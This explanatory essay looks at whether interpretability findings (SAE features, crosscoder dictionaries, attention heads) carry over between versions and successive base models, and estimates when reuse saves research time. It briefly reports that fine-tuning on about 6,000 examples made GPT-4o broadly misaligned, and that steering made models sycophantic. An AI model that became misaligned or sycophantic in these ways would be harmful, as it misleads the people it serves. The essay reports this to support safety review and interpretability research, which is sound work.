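A new model name doesn't necessarily mean a new base. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained base as its chat model V3, and it made V3.1 and V3.2 by training V3 further. Epoch's estimates of total training computation fit this history, rising only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the March 2025 update of V3 to 3.6 × 10²⁴ for V3.1 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, then jumping to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek released new or updated models every few months, but an explanation of the V3 base would have remained at least a reasonable starting point for more than a year.

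A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announces an update, with no new version number, that makes the model's answers more focused and factually reliable. Developers of closed models rarely disclose which releases share a base, so outsiders can't count how often these companies pretrain a new one.

Open weights are easier to track. A developer can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded, and anyone can keep making new versions. Much of the research on fine-tuning in 2026 used Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, both from 2023, and some of the work on SAEs used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers like models that others have already studied, so this doesn't show how long companies keep an old open base in their products.

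### Versions tied to one base

When a provider retires a closed base, it also retires the versions that customers have built on it. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though it gave three months for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Customers who want to review a replacement before switching have to do so within the notice period.

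Apple's adapters are tied even more tightly to a base. According to its 2025 instructions for developers, each adapter for Apple's on-device language model works with only one version of that model, so developers have to train a new adapter whenever Apple updates it. This is because an adapter stores only a correction to the base. Suppose a weight in the base is 2 and the task needs it to be 5, so the adapter adds 3. If the weight is 4 in the next version of the base, the same adapter makes it 7.

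Customers may also build fewer versions of closed models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it on 14 January and won't be able to train a replacement through that service. OpenAI will continue to fine-tune its own models, so an explanation of its base models could still be worth reusing inside the company.

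Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest that somebody who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. For a base trained on 15 trillion tokens, training all of its weights on about 5 trillion more would reach the threshold. But a version far below the threshold can still need a careful review, since OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with about 6,000 examples.

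### Translating features into another model

An SAE trained on one base can't simply run on the next, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions and will in any case use different directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether a simple translation is enough. They trained two maps between the residual streams of a small model A and a larger model B:

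h_B ≈ h_A P_up + b_up

h_A ≈ h_B P_down + b_down

Training penalises errors in both directions and round trips that don't end close to where they began. The pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

To use A's SAE in B, they translate B's activation down, run the SAE on it, and translate the reconstruction back up. The translations can be multiplied into the SAE's own weights, which gives a new SAE for B:

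W_enc′ = P_down W_enc and W_dec′ = W_dec P_up

(The biases change in a similar way.) Translating the SAE this way worked better than chance but not well. When the SAE was moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the share of variance it failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the problem is that the translated SAE can detect only what fits into the smaller model's space. For example, if the larger model's space has two dimensions and the translation keeps only the first, the activation (3, 4) becomes 3 and is translated back as (3, 0).

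The translated SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE initialized this way needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one initialized randomly, even including the computation used to train the maps. The paper's headline 50% saving is therefore the top of the range, and it comes from very small models. With small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than it saved.

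Whether the labels still hold matters more than savings on training. Chen and colleagues compared how features affected next-word predictions in GPT-2 small and medium. Features for sentence structure, such as one active on the last comma of a list, mostly kept their effect. Features for subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. A researcher could therefore retest the subject-matter labels first, but a safety review is also likely to need those labels.

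A feature's label can still be accurate after the feature is translated to another model, but no longer cover everything the feature does. One feature in GPT-2 small increased the attention that a later head paid to the start of the text, which makes the head less active. After translation to GPT-2 medium, it did the same to a head there, but it also had the opposite effect elsewhere in that model, which the researchers couldn't explain.

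All of these pairs come from one family, with the same training data and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). A new generation often changes both, so replacing a base is probably harder than moving between two sizes of the same model.

### One dictionary for two different designs

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different companies, pairing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Earlier crosscoders compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, where most features are shared. The paper's crosscoder has 131,072 features and reserves some of them for each model, so that shared features don't displace those found in only one model.

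To check that the shared features meant the same thing in both models, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to it, then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, weighting each by its closeness in Llama. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way. They had to combine several features because no single one closely matched the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38).

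This is the best sign so far that some findings can carry over to a base with a different origin. A researcher who had labelled Llama's features could use the shared part of the dictionary to propose labels for Qwen's features, then test them by steering.

The dictionary also captured real differences between the models. One feature specific to Qwen controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while steering Llama with the corresponding direction had almost no effect. This feature appeared in all five training runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. But most of the features flagged as specific to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. "Specific" also describes only the feature's direction, and Llama may well represent the same concept in another way.

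Jiralerspong and Bricken also found the Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, and they describe this as a replication in a separate model. However, DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on answers from R1, so both models may have inherited the feature from the same base. If so, this is evidence for reusing explanations across fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't investigate where the feature came from, and DeepSeek's own training data could also have produced it.

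For anyone planning to reuse an explanation, the main shortcoming is that the researchers choose the number of model-specific features in advance. They set it at 5% in the main experiments, so the 95% shared portion is a design assumption, not an estimate of how much carries over. When the split isn't set in advance, the boundary can be unclear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a 2026 comparison of a mixture of experts with an ordinary model, found no clean separation between shared and model-specific features. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the researchers hadn't yet tried their method on frontier models.

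### Attention heads in retrained models

Many circuits consist of named attention heads, so they can carry over only if the next base has heads that do the same jobs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested the easiest case, in which the architecture and data stay the same and only the random starting weights differ. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each kind with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each 12-layer kind, the size of GPT-2 small, five times.

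Each head in one run was matched with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. Similarity here means the cosine similarity between how two heads distribute their attention over the tokens in 100 test prompts. A head's *stability* is its average similarity to its best matches. For example, a head whose best match is 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another has a stability of 0.7, even though it has a good counterpart in only one of those runs.

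In an eight-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and their stability fell further in deeper models. Unstable heads also mattered relatively more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones, so researchers can't assume that heads that don't reappear are unimportant.

These scores probably make heads look more alike than they are. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so the first row of every head's attention table is the same. That alone keeps the similarity of any two heads at or above 0.2 for a five-token text and 0.02 for a 50-token text. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and some of that fall may occur because the identical row has less effect on the score. Two heads can also have the same best match,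 so a high score doesn't guarantee that each head has its own counterpart.

The residual stream was considerably more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the stream, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits those from stitching and crosscoders. An explanation based on directions in the stream seems more likely to hold for a new base than one based on particular heads. Developers could also help by training with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser, which made the heads in deeper models much more stable with almost no loss in performance.

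### When reuse pays

In the earlier estimate, a base study of C months and n reviews of d months each cost C + nd, compared with nC for fresh studies. Reuse is therefore cheaper only if

n > C / (C − d), provided that d is less than C.

Reuse never saves time with a single version. With C = 100 and d = 5, it saves time once there are two versions. If researchers have to retest so many labels that d rises to 80, it takes six versions to save time, because at five both plans take 500 months. If d reaches 100, reuse doesn't save time for any number of versions.

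These are low thresholds for a popular base, so time may be a tighter limit than the number of versions. Ten people sharing 100 months of work need ten months to finish it. A base that was available for 16 months, as GPT-5 was in the API, would then have six months left. If one new version appeared in each of those months, reuse would take 100 + 6 × 5 = 130 months of work, compared with 600 for fresh studies. If d were 80 instead of 5, reuse would take 580 months, saving only 20. For a model available for only five months, the study would finish too late, unless the next release came from the same base.

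Some of the work may also carry over when the base does change. Suppose a share s of the old explanation still holds, and translating and checking it takes v months. Explaining the new base then costs

(1 − s)C + v,

which is less than C only if v is less than sC. If half of the explanation survives and checking it takes 20 months, the new base costs 70 months instead of 100. If checking takes 60, it would be quicker to start again.

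No one has measured s for two successive bases. The 50% saving from stitching covers only the computation for training an SAE, so it isn't an estimate of s. If training takes 10 of the 100 months and labelling and testing take the other 90, halving the training time saves only 5 months.

Researchers can estimate most of these quantities themselves for an open base, and they have until people stop using the weights to do it. Only the developer of a closed base knows how many versions share it and when the developer plans to replace it, so only the developer can tell in advance whether a long study would be worth the effort.
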